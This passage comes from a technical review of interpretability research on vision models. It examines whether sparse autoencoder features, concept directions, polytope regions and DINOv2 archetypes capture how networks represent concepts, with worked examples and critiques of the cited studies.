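They also measured whether such altered pictures help to predict a feature's activation. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, was given examples of photographs that activated a feature strongly and weakly, and had to choose which of two similar photographs activated it more. Adding the altered pictures improved its accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in seven of eight settings and lowered it by 0.7 points in the eighth. The contrasting, weakly activating photographs had helped more, by 1.7 to 6.9 points.

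Control over the features was imperfect. When Gu and colleagues changed a single image-patch feature, its measured response went in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from random changes. For features that summarise the whole image, the figure was 87.0%, but changing one of these required combining many patch directions. Some details in the pictures may also come from the decoder rather than the direction, as with other learned image generators. For the whole-image features, Gu and colleagues compared their method with following the gradient directly, which distorted the pictures at much lower strengths, but they didn't compare it with random directions.

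### Do the directions belong to the network or to the method?

Every direction exists in activation space, so the dispute over sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is about whether they find directions that the network itself uses or just convenient ones for summarising the data.

The strongest case that the method is responsible comes from language models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some parts kept at or near their random starting values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on an automatic test of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. If nearly random directions do this well, high scores on these tests can't establish that the learned directions are the right ones.

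But the restricted SAEs were only partly random. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, r. It could still become 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is any learned direction perpendicular to r. Its similarity to u would then be 0.6, while two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. In another version, the decoder stayed fixed but the encoder could learn. The encoder determines which inputs activate a feature, so these features could be interpretable even though the directions used to rebuild the activations were random.

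A version with a fixed random encoder avoids this objection because training changes only the thresholds and the decoder. Even then, the top-activating examples might share a topic for the geometric reasons that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true directions were known. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and mixed about 20 of them to make each data point. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of SAE reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions and TopK recovered 43%. The SAEs recovered mostly the common directions. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, a close variant, recovered 3 of the 3,200.

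The data consisted entirely of sums of fixed directions, yet most SAEs missed nearly all of them. This undermines claims that an SAE has found a network's features. It also means that a vision network may have a direction for a concept even if an SAE doesn't find one.

What a random baseline can show also depends on which part is random. Klindt and colleagues used an untrained network and found that much of the advantage over neurons apparently didn't come from what the network learned. Klotz and colleagues used an untrained SAE and found that training the SAE helps to find human concepts. Ferrando and colleagues used random directions and found that a description is specific to the direction that produced it. None of these results shows that the SAE's list of directions is the only good one or the one the network uses. Bau and colleagues' rotation test had already shown that neurons match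 human concepts better than random axes do, so a search method also needs to outperform the neurons.

On balance, the evidence suggests that trained SAEs find some directions that respond to specific visual properties and influence the network's later computation. It doesn't support treating the full set of directions as the concepts the network itself uses. The size of the SAE affects whether a concept gets one direction or several, and the sparsity penalty can favour a single direction for distinct things that happen to occur together.

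In one of their working definitions, Elhage and colleagues describe a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron. This definition suggests a test that depends less on the SAE. Researchers could train small and large versions of the same vision network, find directions in the small one with an SAE, and check whether neurons in the large one respond to the same images across the full range of activations. They could use random directions from the small network as a baseline. If an SAE direction matched a neuron much more closely than the random directions did, it would be hard to dismiss as a product of the SAE, because the large network's neurons don't depend on one.

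## Do current vision models encode a concept along one direction?

With an SAE, researchers find directions first and then work out what they represent. They can also start from a concept, change it in many images, and average the resulting changes in activations to get a concept direction. If a network has a single direction for dirt, dirtying a kitchen should move the activations in roughly the same direction as dirtying a carpet. The king and queen arithmetic relies on a similar shared offset.

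Sonthalia and colleagues looked for shared directions of this kind in 46 vision models, using ten concepts. The models include ordinary classifiers, models that learn from images alone, and models like CLIP that learn from images with captions. Three of the concepts are the changes from two to three, from dog to horse and from young to old. The other seven are changes in an attribute, such as clean to dirty. Each concept appears in several kinds of image, which the paper calls regimes. For example, two and three appear as handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and dots.

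### Pairing images that differ in one concept

Photographs that differ in only one concept hardly exist, whereas word pairs like king and queen are easy to write down. Even a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 will usually differ in slant and thickness as well. Sonthalia and colleagues therefore used approximate pairs. They took equal numbers of 2s and 3s of the same kind and matched them one-to-one so that the total distance between paired activation vectors was as small as possible. If the activations reflect thickness, thin 2s should be paired with thin 3s.

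Each pair k then gives a displacement Δₖ, the activations for the 3 minus those for the 2. The paper's main measure, direction consistency, is

DC = (1/n) · Σₖ cos(Δₖ, v₋ₖ)

where n is the number of pairs and v₋ₖ is the average of all the displacements except Δₖ. Leaving out Δₖ matters because a displacement always resembles an average that includes it. To test whether a direction carries over to another kind of image, they took the average displacement for fingers, say, and calculated its average cosine with the displacements for digits.

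How we pair the images doesn't affect the average displacement, because the displacements always add up to the sum of all the 3s minus the sum of all the 2s. Bad pairs therefore don't change the concept direction, but they scatter the individual displacements more, which lowers the consistency. A bias in the collection is more serious. If the dirty kitchens also tend to be older, the average displacement will include age, and better pairing can't remove it.

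### What a consistency of 0.5 means

Suppose two displacements in a three-neuron layer are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Both contain the same step of 1 along the first axis, and each also has a sideways step of its own. Multiplying the matching entries and adding gives 1, and both displacements have length √2, so the cosine is

1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5

This is an angle of 60 degrees. With only these two pairs, the average of "the others" is the other displacement, so the direction consistency is also 0.5.

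With more pairs, the same amount of scatter gives a higher consistency score. Suppose 100 displacements share a step of length 1, and each also has a sideways step of length 1 at right angles to all the others. Averaging 99 of them keeps the shared step but shrinks the sideways part to about 0.1, so the score rises to 0.70. It would fall back to 0.5 if the sideways steps were about 1.7 times as long as the shared step, and any two displacements would then have a cosine of only about 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees.

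A consistency of 0.5 over 100 pairs is far above chance, because unrelated directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.03. But the shared direction accounts for only about a quarter of each displacement's squared length. Adding the average displacement to the activations for a 2 would move them towards the 3s as a group, but the result would usually still be some distance from the activations for that 2's own partner.

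### The same concept in different kinds of image

As a baseline, Sonthalia and colleagues replaced the matched pairs with random pairs drawn from all the images for a concept. A random pair is as likely to run in one direction as in the opposite one, so the baseline is close to zero. They then counted how often the real scores were significantly higher:

| Change | Above baseline within one kind of image | Above baseline across kinds | Correlation across models (Kendall's τ) |
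|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → horse | 100.0% | 99.3% | 0.89 |
| Young → old | 100.0% | 94.6% | 0.53 |
| Foggy → sunny | 99.6% | 85.5% | 0.77 |
| Ancient → modern | 100.0% | 81.7% | 0.57 |
| Bright → dark | 99.5% | 77.2% | 0.79 |
| Ripe → unripe | 100.0% | 68.5% | 0.38 |
| Clean → dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% | 0.59 |
| 2 → 3 | 100.0% | 46.9% | 0.68 |
| Cooked → raw | 97.8% | 44.7% | 0.51 |
| Dry → wet | 97.8% | 18.3% | 0.52 |
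| All tests | 99.1% | 52.2% | – |

Nearly every model has a detectable direction for every concept within one kind of image, but only about half of the tests for a direction shared across kinds of image succeed. Sonthalia and colleagues call this fragmented linearity. A fragmented model has one direction for turning two fingers into three and another for turning the digit 2 into a 3, and the two directions have little or nothing in common.

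The concepts that carry over best have visual cues that stay similar across different kinds of images. A horse has much the same shape in a photograph and a sketch, and old faces and old hands both have wrinkles. Wet things look much less alike, and a handwritten 3 is not shaped like three spheres.

The difference between models is clearest for the change from two to three. In each cell of this table, the left number is for a supervised vision transformer, which learned to classify labelled images, and the right number is for a CLIP model. A dash means the score was indistinguishable from the baseline.

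| Direction taken from | Tested on dots | Tested on fingers | Tested on digits | Tested on spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.04 / 0.11 | – / 0.17 | 0.05 / 0.29 |
| Fingers | 0.03 / 0.08 | 0.59 / 0.74 | – / 0.23 | – / 0.25 |
| Digits | 0.03 / 0.13 | – / 0.26 | 0.45 / 0.66 | – / 0.17 |
| Spheres | – / 0.21 | – / 0.26 | – / 0.16 | 0.46 / 0.72 |

The paper's fragmentation score is the share of cross-kind tests that fail. For 2 → 3, the supervised model fails 8 of 12 tests, a score of 0.67, while CLIP fails none. For clean → dirty, the supervised model fails 11 of 12 and CLIP fails one.

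Captions are a plausible reason for CLIP's advantage, because people use the word "three" for fingers, spheres and digits. The results for DINOv3, which learns from images alone, fit this explanation well. Its 2 → 3 directions carried over weakly between dots, fingers and spheres, with scores of 0.08 to 0.12 in all six tests, but all six tests involving handwritten digits failed. Three dots and three fingers share something visible, while only convention connects them to the symbol 3. However, this is a pattern in one model, and CLIP and DINOv3 differ in more than their use of captions.

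### Significant does not mean large

CLIP does not have a single direction for 2 → 3, even though its fragmentation score is 0. Scatter among the digit displacements lowers every direction's score on digits, including that of the digits' own direction. We can roughly correct for this by dividing another direction's score on digits by the score of the digits' own direction. CLIP's finger direction scores 0.23 on digits and the digits' own direction scores 0.66, which suggests a cosine of about 0.35 between the two average directions. Over all 12 combinations, the corrected cosine averages about 0.29, or 73 degrees. CLIP's four directions for 2 → 3 are therefore much closer together than expected by chance, but still closer to perpendicular than to parallel.

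In the supervised model, a score of 0.04 counts as significant, although it corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees. Significance also depends on the number of images and the number of tests. Sonthalia and colleagues used 100 images of each number but only 30 for each state of an attribute like wetness. They also set a stricter threshold for concepts with more kinds of image, requiring p < 0.003 for four kinds and p < 0.0005 for ten, the most for any attribute. Some of the gap between 46.9% for 2 → 3 and 18.3% for dry → wet may therefore come from the tests rather than the models.

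Ranking models by their number of significant results can also give a different order from ranking them by score. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, passed 7 of the 12 cross-kind tests for clean → dirty, compared with CLIP's 11. But its direction for rooms scored 0.61 on kitchens, compared with 0.19 for CLIP's.

The 99.1% success rate within one kind of image is weaker evidence than it seems. The average displacement is the difference between the average 3 and the average 2, so a direction will be detectable almost whenever those averages differ, for whatever reason. Even an untrained network might often pass, and all 46 models were trained, so the results don't rule this out. The results across kinds of image are much more informative, because a quirk of the finger photographs is unlikely to appear in the handwritten digits too.

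Models that are more consistent within one kind of image also tend to be more consistent across kinds. Kendall's τ measures how often the two rankings put a pair of models in the same order. The lowest value in the table, 0.38, means that the rankings agree on about 69% of pairs, and the highest, 0.89, means that they agree on about 94%. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that separate directions converge on a shared one as models improve, but they do not claim that one causes the other.

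Part of this correlation probably comes from how the score is calculated. If two average directions have a cosine of 0.3 and the consistency within each kind is 0.4, the score across kinds will be about 0.12. If the scatter falls and the consistency rises to 0.8, the score across kinds doubles to 0.24, even though the average directions are no closer together. This can't explain the whole difference between the two models in the table, because the supervised model's corrected cosines are never above about 0.11. But the corrected cosines would be a better test of convergence than the raw scores.

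Sonthalia and colleagues also used each direction to classify another kind of image. They projected the new images onto the direction and split them at a midpoint estimated from five images of each class. Accuracy was higher in models with stronger consistency across kinds of image (τ between 0.53 and 0.77 for the three concepts they plotted). The directions therefore carry some usable information from one kind of image to another, but the classifier needs a few labelled images of the new kind to place the midpoint.

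### Adding attributes to objects

Direction consistency ignores the length of the displacements. A stricter test is whether the vector for a red car is the sum of a vector for red and a vector for car. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) found that this holds approximately for CLIP's text vectors, and called the summed vectors "ideal words".

Images are harder to work with than phrases because a photograph of a red car also shows things that the phrase "a red car" doesn't mention, such as a road, a driver and perhaps a blue sky. Some combinations, such as blue dogs, almost never occur in photographs. CLIP adds a further complication. It compares vectors only by angle, so researchers can scale them all to length one, which puts them on the surface of a sphere, but the sum of two points on that sphere usually isn't on it.

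Berasi, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *Not Only Text*, deal with this by flattening the sphere before they add anything:

1. Find the centre of the images, the point on the sphere with the smallest average squared distance to them.
2. Replace each image's point with an arrow that gives its direction and distance from the centre. This works like a map that shows the correct direction and distance of every city from London. The flat surface that holds the arrows is the tangent space.
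3. Average the arrows for each combination, such as red cars, giving more weight to images that match the caption well.
4. Average the red combinations to get an arrow for red, and the car combinations to get an arrow for car.
5. Add the two arrows and wrap the result back onto the sphere.

The result is a predicted vector for a red car. To classify a new photograph, they find the combination whose predicted vector is closest to the photograph's. They report that this works better than adding the vectors without flattening, and conclude that plain linear structure isn't enough for images.

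The supplement to *Not Only Text* (2025) reports mixed accuracies. On shoes labelled by material and type, the predicted vectors identified 55.9% of combinations that were missing from the training images, compared with 45.7% for CLIP's usual method of matching images to captions. On everyday objects in various states, such as mossy roots and rusty buckets, the predicted vectors did worse than the captions, at 36.1% compared with 45.3%. The predicted vectors also had an advantage on shoes unrelated to addition because they, unlike the captions, came from labelled photographs of shoes.

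The weak result on everyday objects may partly come from the averaging. Suppose that red car is at (1, 1), blue car at (−1, 1) and red dress at (1, −1), and there are no pictures of a blue dress. If the vectors add perfectly, the blue dress must be at

blue car + red dress − red car = (−1, −1)

which is the king and queen arithmetic again. Averaging the available combinations as in steps 3 and 4, and then adding the arrows for blue and dress to the centre, gives (−0.33, −0.33) instead. The prediction is too close to the middle even though the data are perfectly additive. The collection of everyday objects has 30,338 training images for 28,175 possible combinations, so it has many such gaps.

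Berasi and colleagues also used the image generator Stable Diffusion to turn some predicted vectors into pictures. When they multiplied the vector for "burnt" by larger numbers before adding it to the one for "pizza", the pizza looked more burnt, as expected if a longer vector means more of a feature. Other vectors included things that tend to accompany the concept. Adding the vector for "boat" produced water, even in a desert. Adding the vectors for "tiger" and "horse" produced something like a zebra, and adding those for "dog" and "forest" produced something like a bear.

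These errors illustrate that a concept direction contains whatever usually changes along with the concept. More recently, *How can embedding models bind concepts?* added vectors for whole objects instead of attributes, and reported that the sums explain 75 to 84% of the variation in CLIP's image vectors for one set of synthetic scenes, and 90 to 92% for text. *Compositionality with Primitives* (2026) extended the method of Berasi and colleagues to models whose vectors lie on surfaces with other kinds of curvature.

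### Putting images in order along one axis

A weaker requirement is that some direction puts images in the right order, for instance from the youngest face to the oldest. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, tested this on seven vision models. They fitted a linear formula to labelled images and measured how well it ordered new ones, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for none. For comparison, they also fitted the formula to untrained networks, fitted a small nonlinear network to the same vectors, and retrained the vision models themselves for the task. Averaged over the seven models, some of the results were:

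| Property | Untrained network | One direction | Nonlinear readout | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of a face | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Size of a crowd | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Head up or down | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Head turned left or right | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Head tilted sideways | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.86 |

For age and crowd size, a single direction captures nearly all the information that the nonlinear readout can find. For head turns and tilts, most of the information is missing from the vectors, so curved representations aren't the main reason a single direction fails. Untrained networks score 0.41 for looking up or down, so comparing a trained model's score with zero can be misleading.

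The age direction is easy to find. On one collection of faces, the difference between the vectors of two photographs, one from each end of the age range, gave a direction with a correlation of about 0.75 with age.

But two collections of faces, Adience and UTKFace, gave age directions with a cosine of only 0.36, about 69 degrees apart. The Adience direction still ordered the UTKFace faces by age with a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.81 for UTKFace's own direction. Quite different directions can therefore give similar orderings, so ordering faces well by age doesn't show that a direction is the only one for age. Nor does ordering images well by a concept always show that the direction represents that concept. A direction fitted to people's judgments of how attractive photographs were ordered one set of crowd pictures by crowd size with a correlation of 0.49, probably because of an accidental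 connection between the two collections.

### Varied combinations matter more than extra images

The models that share directions across kinds of image may have been trained on more varied combinations of concepts. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested the effect of this variety by training networks from scratch on simple images with two labelled properties, such as colour and shape. They controlled which combinations appeared in training and tested the networks on the rest.

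Extra images of the same combinations hardly helped. With four times as many, accuracy on new combinations was still 60 to 80 points lower than on familiar ones. Adding new combinations made a large difference:

- With fewer than about 10% of the combinations, the networks performed at chance on new ones, and even a probe trained on every combination could not read the properties reliably.
- With 25 to 75%, a probe could read both properties perfectly, but the networks got only 60 to 80% of new combinations right.
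- With more than 75%, sums of one vector per property explained over 80% of the variation in the activations, and accuracy on new combinations was above 90% on most datasets.

In the middle stage, a trained network has a concept that can be read from its activations, even though changing the concept doesn't move them in a common direction. This stage could also explain fragmentation. A network that rarely needs to relate dirty carpets to dirty pools can learn to recognise each separately, and nothing in its training forces it to use the same direction for both.

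Uselis and colleagues prove that if a network's activations are exact sums of a colour vector and a shape vector, and these vectors are sufficiently independent, a linear classifier needs only two combinations per colour and per shape to get all the others right. In their experiments, however, activations became strongly additive only after the network had been trained on most of the combinations, which left few to generalise to. Real datasets cover a much smaller share of the possible combinations. Even LAION-400M, with about 400 million captioned images, has few or no images of things like a melted apple.

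They also looked for additive structure in existing models by learning the vectors from two combinations per value. The best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one property in every dataset, with CLIP doing best on colour and DINOv2 on properties such as shape and orientation. None reached the perfect accuracy that exact sums would allow. The controlled experiments are good evidence that variety in the training data causes additive structure in small, artificial settings, but nobody has varied a large model's training data in this way.

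### Changing a gorilla's sex

All of these tests observe activations without changing them, so they can't show whether a network uses a concept direction. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (Nolting, Schild and colleagues, 2026) went further with a DINOv3 model that recognises individual gorillas in camera-trap photographs. The model had been fine-tuned to place photographs of the same gorilla close together, using the animals' identities but no labels for sex or age.

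A linear probe could still detect both sex and age. Given photographs of a male and a female gorilla that the model had never seen, the probe gave the male the higher score 91% of the time. The equivalent figure for pairs of an adult and a younger gorilla was 89%. Training the probe on one photograph of each of 46 gorillas was enough to find a strong sex direction.

To test whether the model uses this direction, Nolting and colleagues added it to the activations in a middle layer, shifting each photograph's representation towards the opposite sex. They then ran the rest of the network as usual and used its output to find the most similar other gorilla. In 24% of cases, the match changed from a gorilla of the same sex to one of the opposite sex, compared with less than 4% for random directions of the same length. Fewer than 1% of the altered photographs produced outputs outside the model's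 normal range, so abnormal outputs can't explain most of the changed matches.

This is good evidence that the direction affects recognition. However, random directions are a fairly weak control because most of them barely overlap with the few hundred combinations of neurons that vary much between gorillas. A stricter control, using a direction that separates two arbitrary groups of gorillas, would show how much of the 24% is specific to sex.

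The same method mostly failed for age. Moving photographs towards the opposite age group had a substantial effect only at strengths that also moved many of them outside the normal range. Nolting and colleagues found that gorillas with the same age label form tighter clusters, which makes it hard to move a gorilla out of its cluster without breaking the representation. Probes predicted age almost as well as sex, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether an intervention will work.

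It also matters how researchers calculate the direction. The difference between the average male and the average female, the kind of direction Sonthalia and colleagues measured, scored only 0.77 at separating the sexes, compared with 0.91 for the probe. Nolting and colleagues used the probe's direction for their interventions, but the direction used to detect a concept can differ from the one used to change it. It would be useful to know whether the difference of averages would have changed more matches.

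The sex direction may also encode more than sex. Nolting and colleagues traced which parts of a photograph influenced the probe and found that, in pictures of nursing females, it often relied on the infant. Males who were not fully grown fell between the adult females and the mature silverback males, which makes biological sense because people also find them hard to classify.

The direction also depends on the model's most recent training. The sex directions from before and after the gorilla training had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the first layer but only 0.25 in the last, even though sex could be read about equally well from both versions of the model. Sonthalia and colleagues measured only final-layer activations, where directions may be most specific to the training task, so the fragmentation they found doesn't rule out a shared direction for "three" in earlier layers. Running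 their test on every layer would show whether there is one.

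## Could meaning lie in regions rather than directions?

In many vision models, the direction that turns two raised fingers into three has little in common with the direction that turns a handwritten 2 into a 3. One possible explanation is that a direction has a stable meaning only in part of the activation space. The basic unit of meaning might then be a region, and a direction might just be a convenient way to describe changes within it.

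Researchers have proposed several pictures along these lines. They differ most clearly over the point halfway between two features, such as cats and cars, and over points far beyond either of them:

| What carries meaning | Halfway between two features | Much further along a direction |
|---|---|---|
| A direction | Some of each feature | More of the same feature |
| A group of neighbouring regions | Depends on which boundaries lie in between | The meaning can change at a boundary |
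| What the network does in a region | Changes only where the line crosses a boundary | Stays the same until the next boundary |
| Closeness to landmark points | A real blend if both features belong to one group | The meaning peaks at the landmark, then breaks down |

### Cutting the space into linear pieces

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) offers the second picture. Each ReLU neuron splits the space of its inputs in two along a flat boundary, with the neuron on (above zero) on one side and off on the other. Together, the neurons in a network cut the space into a huge number of flat-sided pieces, or polytopes. No neuron switches on or off inside a polytope, so the network multiplies every point there by the same matrix and adds the same vector.

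Suppose a layer with activations x and y feeds two neurons in the next layer:

cat = ReLU(x − y − 3)

car = ReLU(y − x − 3)

| Activations (x, y) | Cat neuron | Car neuron | On/off code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 3 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| (3, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| (0, 6) | 0 | 3 | 0, 1 |
| (12, 0) | 9 | 0 | 1, 0 |

Both neurons have zero activation at the midpoint between (6, 0) and (0, 6), because the line between those points passes through a region where both are off. If one linear formula applied along the whole line, each neuron's activation would be 1.5 at the midpoint. Distance along a direction also matters. Doubling (6, 0) triples the cat neuron's activation, and halving it switches the neuron off.

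A single polytope is too small to be a useful unit of meaning, because the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Black and colleagues therefore suggest that a feature is a group of neighbouring polytopes. Two neighbours differ in the state of only one neuron, so the network usually does similar things in both. The number of boundaries between two points is the number of places where their on/off codes differ, which is two for (6, 0) and (0, 6).

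### Do the boundaries follow meaning?

Black and colleagues first clustered nearby activations in GoogLeNet and the language model GPT-2. They report that most clusters had a single meaning, such as one type of animal. Clustering the on/off codes worked as well, even though the codes leave out how strongly each neuron responds.

This is weak evidence for regions over directions. The paper gives no count of clusters with and without a clear meaning, and Klindt and colleagues found that clusters beat neurons even in an untrained network. Nearby activations also tend to point in similar directions, so both accounts predict coherent clusters. And clustering gives each image only one label, so it can't separate the redness of a red car from the car.

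The test of boundaries is better because it includes an untrained network. For pairs of images, Black and colleagues counted the differences between the two images' codes and divided by the distance between their activations. They needed to divide because images of different classes are further apart, and a longer line crosses more boundaries regardless of class. In the trained network, but not the untrained one, boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but far too consistent to be due to chance, and it grew in later layers.

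Black and colleagues also interpolated between the activations of two images from different classes, following an arc instead of a straight line. The network predicted several other classes along the path. So the later layers may process a point between a cat and a car as neither one, nor as a mixture. The boundaries between regions were densest in the middle of the path, where the prediction changed most, although the researchers describe this trend as relatively weak.

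A third prediction was only partly right. If boundaries mark the limits of a direction's meaning, scaling an activation vector up or down should change the network's answer mainly where boundaries are dense. Scaling down crossed a dense band of boundaries about halfway to zero. Scaling up crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the answer still changed. The boundaries therefore seem to mark where a direction's meaning starts, but not where it stops, as the vector grows.

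Black and colleagues' most important result for this debate counts against a strong version of their own polytope account, under which even the best directions should change meaning as they cross boundaries. They tested this with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates activations as sums of positive multiples of a few directions. In one layer of GPT-2, they found 64 directions and looked at which clusters lay closest to each one. The directions were largely monosemantic, meaning that each represented a single concept, and the same procedure found monosemantic directions in GoogLeNet.

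Some directions, then, keep their meaning across many polytopes. However, the published plots for GPT-2 cover only the activations most similar to each direction, so they omit weaker matches, as top-activating images do.

### Describing a region by what the network does there

In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) keep the polytopes but look for directions in a different space. They summarise each polytope by how the network's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. In the cat region of the earlier example, raising x by 1 raises the total of the two outputs by 1, and raising y by 1 lowers it by 1, so the summary is (1, −1). In the car region it is (−1, 1), and in the middle region, where both neurons are off, it is (0, 0).

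Walker and colleagues call this summary the region's centroid. In general, if J is the matrix the network applies in a region, with one row for each output, the centroid is the sum of J's rows. The name is misleading, because a centroid is not the middle of a cluster of activations and may lie outside its own region. For example, the cat region's centroid is (1, −1). At that point the cat neuron's weighted sum is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so the centroid lies in the middle region.

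Walker and colleagues hypothesise that features are directions in the space of centroids. They use centroids because a probe on activations can detect a property that the later layers ignore, whereas a centroid depends on what those layers respond to. To test the hypothesis, they coloured pictures of clothing and varied how closely the colour matched the type of clothing. They then trained networks to recognise the clothing and probes to recover the colour. They report that probes on centroids were less likely than probes on activations to pick up colour as a spurious feature, one that doesn't influence the network's output.

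In a ResNet-50, the centroids for two kinds of texture also separated along different directions. This is only an illustration, since two groups of images often separate in a plot like this.

Centroids also discard information. The points (6, 0) and (12, 0) have the same centroid, but the cat neuron's activation is 3 for one and 9 for the other. In a ReLU network, faint and strong versions of a feature have the same centroid unless the difference crosses a boundary. Adding up the rows can also hide an effect, because an input that raises one output and lowers another by the same amount contributes zero. Centroids are therefore more useful for checking whether the network uses a property than as a replacement for activations.

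### A dictionary for DINOv2

The landmark picture comes from work on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes an activation vector, or token, for each one, plus a few extra tokens that belong to no patch. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 directions on these tokens. The autoencoder uses about eight directions per token and reproduces over 88% of the variation. Because ordinary sparse autoencoders tend to find different directions each time they are trained, the researchers required every direction to be a weighted average of real activations.

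Some of the directions would be easy to misread from a heat map. For several animals, one of the most important directions for classification was active everywhere except on the animal. It looked like a background detector, but it switched off when the researchers removed the animal from the picture. Hundreds of other directions were active only on the extra tokens, and those that Fel and colleagues examined responded to properties of the whole image, such as lighting and motion blur.

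They used the dictionary to test a demanding form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which the directions are nearly perpendicular and only a few are active at once. The dictionary departed from this in several ways:

- Many directions were more alike than random ones would be. There was room to spread them out, since a separate calculation found 32,000 directions in the same space with no cosine similarity above about 0.066.
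- Some pairs were almost exactly opposite, such as the directions for white shirts and black shirts.
- Three directions were active across the whole dataset. They encoded whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image.

Some of the departures measured in the dictionary may come from the method rather than from DINOv2. Requiring directions to be weighted averages of real activations favours similar directions, because the averages share whatever those activations have in common. The SAE also can't use negative strengths, so it needs two opposite directions to represent a single axis from black to white. Even if all the departures come from DINOv2, they are evidence against the directions being nearly perpendicular and sparse, not against the basic idea that features are directions.

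### Blending landmarks

Fel and colleagues propose that a token is the sum of a few convex mixtures, each from a different group of landmark points, which they call archetypes. One group might contain animals and another colours. A convex mixture is a weighted average whose weights are never negative and add up to 1. They call this proposal the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, after the Minkowski sum, which adds sets of points together.

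Suppose the rabbit archetype is at (10, 2) and the cat archetype is at (2, 10). A mixture of three quarters rabbit and one quarter cat is at

0.75 × (10, 2) + 0.25 × (2, 10) = (8, 4)

If white is at (3, 0) and brown is at (0, 3), an equal mixture of the two adds (1.5, 1.5), which puts the token at (9.5, 5.5).

Moving along a direction should eventually stop making sense. Ignoring colour, the point halfway between cat and rabbit is (6, 6). Adding (4, −4) gives the rabbit at (10, 2). Adding (4, −4) again gives (14, −2), which is 1.5 times the rabbit minus 0.5 times the cat. A mixture can't have a negative weight, so this point doesn't correspond to any animal in the group. If features were directions with no limit, it would be a more intense rabbit.

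Every point between the rabbit and the cat, by contrast, is a valid mixture, so interpolating between them should stay meaningful. This holds only within a group. If one token uses the animal group and another uses a vehicle group, the weights in each group add up to only 0.5 at the midpoint, but a mixture's weights must add up to 1. The hypothesis therefore gives no reason to expect a meaningful blend of a rabbit and a truck, unless both belong to some larger group.

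The theoretical case for the hypothesis comes from how transformers work. An attention head takes a weighted average of vectors from the image's tokens, with positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer adds the outputs of several heads. The layer's output is therefore always a sum of convex mixtures. But the averaged vectors are different for every image, so this doesn't establish that the model has fixed landmarks for rabbits or brown. The argument also doesn't apply to GoogLeNet, which has no attention heads.

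### Testing the landmark picture

Fel and colleagues call their empirical evidence preliminary. In one test, they moved in a straight line between two tokens and measured the distance to the nearest real data. The line quickly left the data, while a path through a network of neighbouring tokens stayed close. They present this as support for the hypothesis.

This test provides little support for the hypothesis, because the second path consists of steps between real tokens and so stays near the data almost automatically. The hypothesis also doesn't easily explain why the straight lines leave the data, since a sum of convex sets is itself convex and so contains the whole line between any two of its points. The lines can leave the data only if the two tokens use different groups of archetypes, or if real tokens fill only part of the space the hypothesis allows. Still, the measurement is a useful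 warning about interpolating between activation vectors, because the points in between may be unlike anything DINOv2 produces from a real image.

In another test, ten archetypes per image were enough to reproduce that image's tokens with a lower error than a sparse autoencoder. This is impressive for such a restricted method, but the archetypes had an advantage because they were fitted to each image separately, while the autoencoder's dictionary has to work for all images. Ten archetypes also span at most nine dimensions, and the best flat nine-dimensional fit would have a squared error at least as low. The result may therefore show only that the tokens of one image occupy few dimensions, which Fel and colleagues had already found. A comparison with that flat fit would show how much error the mixture rule adds. If it added almost none, the case for archetypes would be stronger.

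A better test would add a direction to the activations at increasing strengths, starting from different images. If landmarks are real, the best strength should depend on the starting point. In the earlier example, going from the midpoint to the rabbit takes a step of (4, −4), but going from the cat takes (8, −8). Finding that very strong changes break the model would not settle whether landmarks are real, because the polytope account also allows meanings to change at a distance, and a network may behave oddly at any activation far outside its usual range.

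Even if the hypothesis is true, it may be impossible to work out the mixtures from the activations alone. The token at (9.5, 5.5) could also be seven eighths rabbit and one eighth cat, at (9, 3), plus a colour that is one sixth white and five sixths brown, at (0.5, 2.5). Fel and colleagues prove that the groups themselves are generally ambiguous too. They suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to narrow the possibilities.

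### What would count as a refutation?

Regions are even harder to refute than directions. With enough small regions, a researcher can enclose any set of photographs and call the result a feature. The demand of Lee and colleagues that a claim of linearity name its model, layer, feature and dataset is therefore relevant to all of these accounts. For an image x with activations h(x) and a feature value y(x), such a claim is that there are weights W and a constant b for which

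average of loss(W·h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

over the chosen dataset. The loss measures the error on each image, and ε is the largest average error allowed. Suppose ε is 5% and a formula for fur is wrong on 4% of pet photographs, while no formula gets below 12% on cartoons. Fur is then linearly represented for the photographs but not for the cartoons, even though the network is the same.

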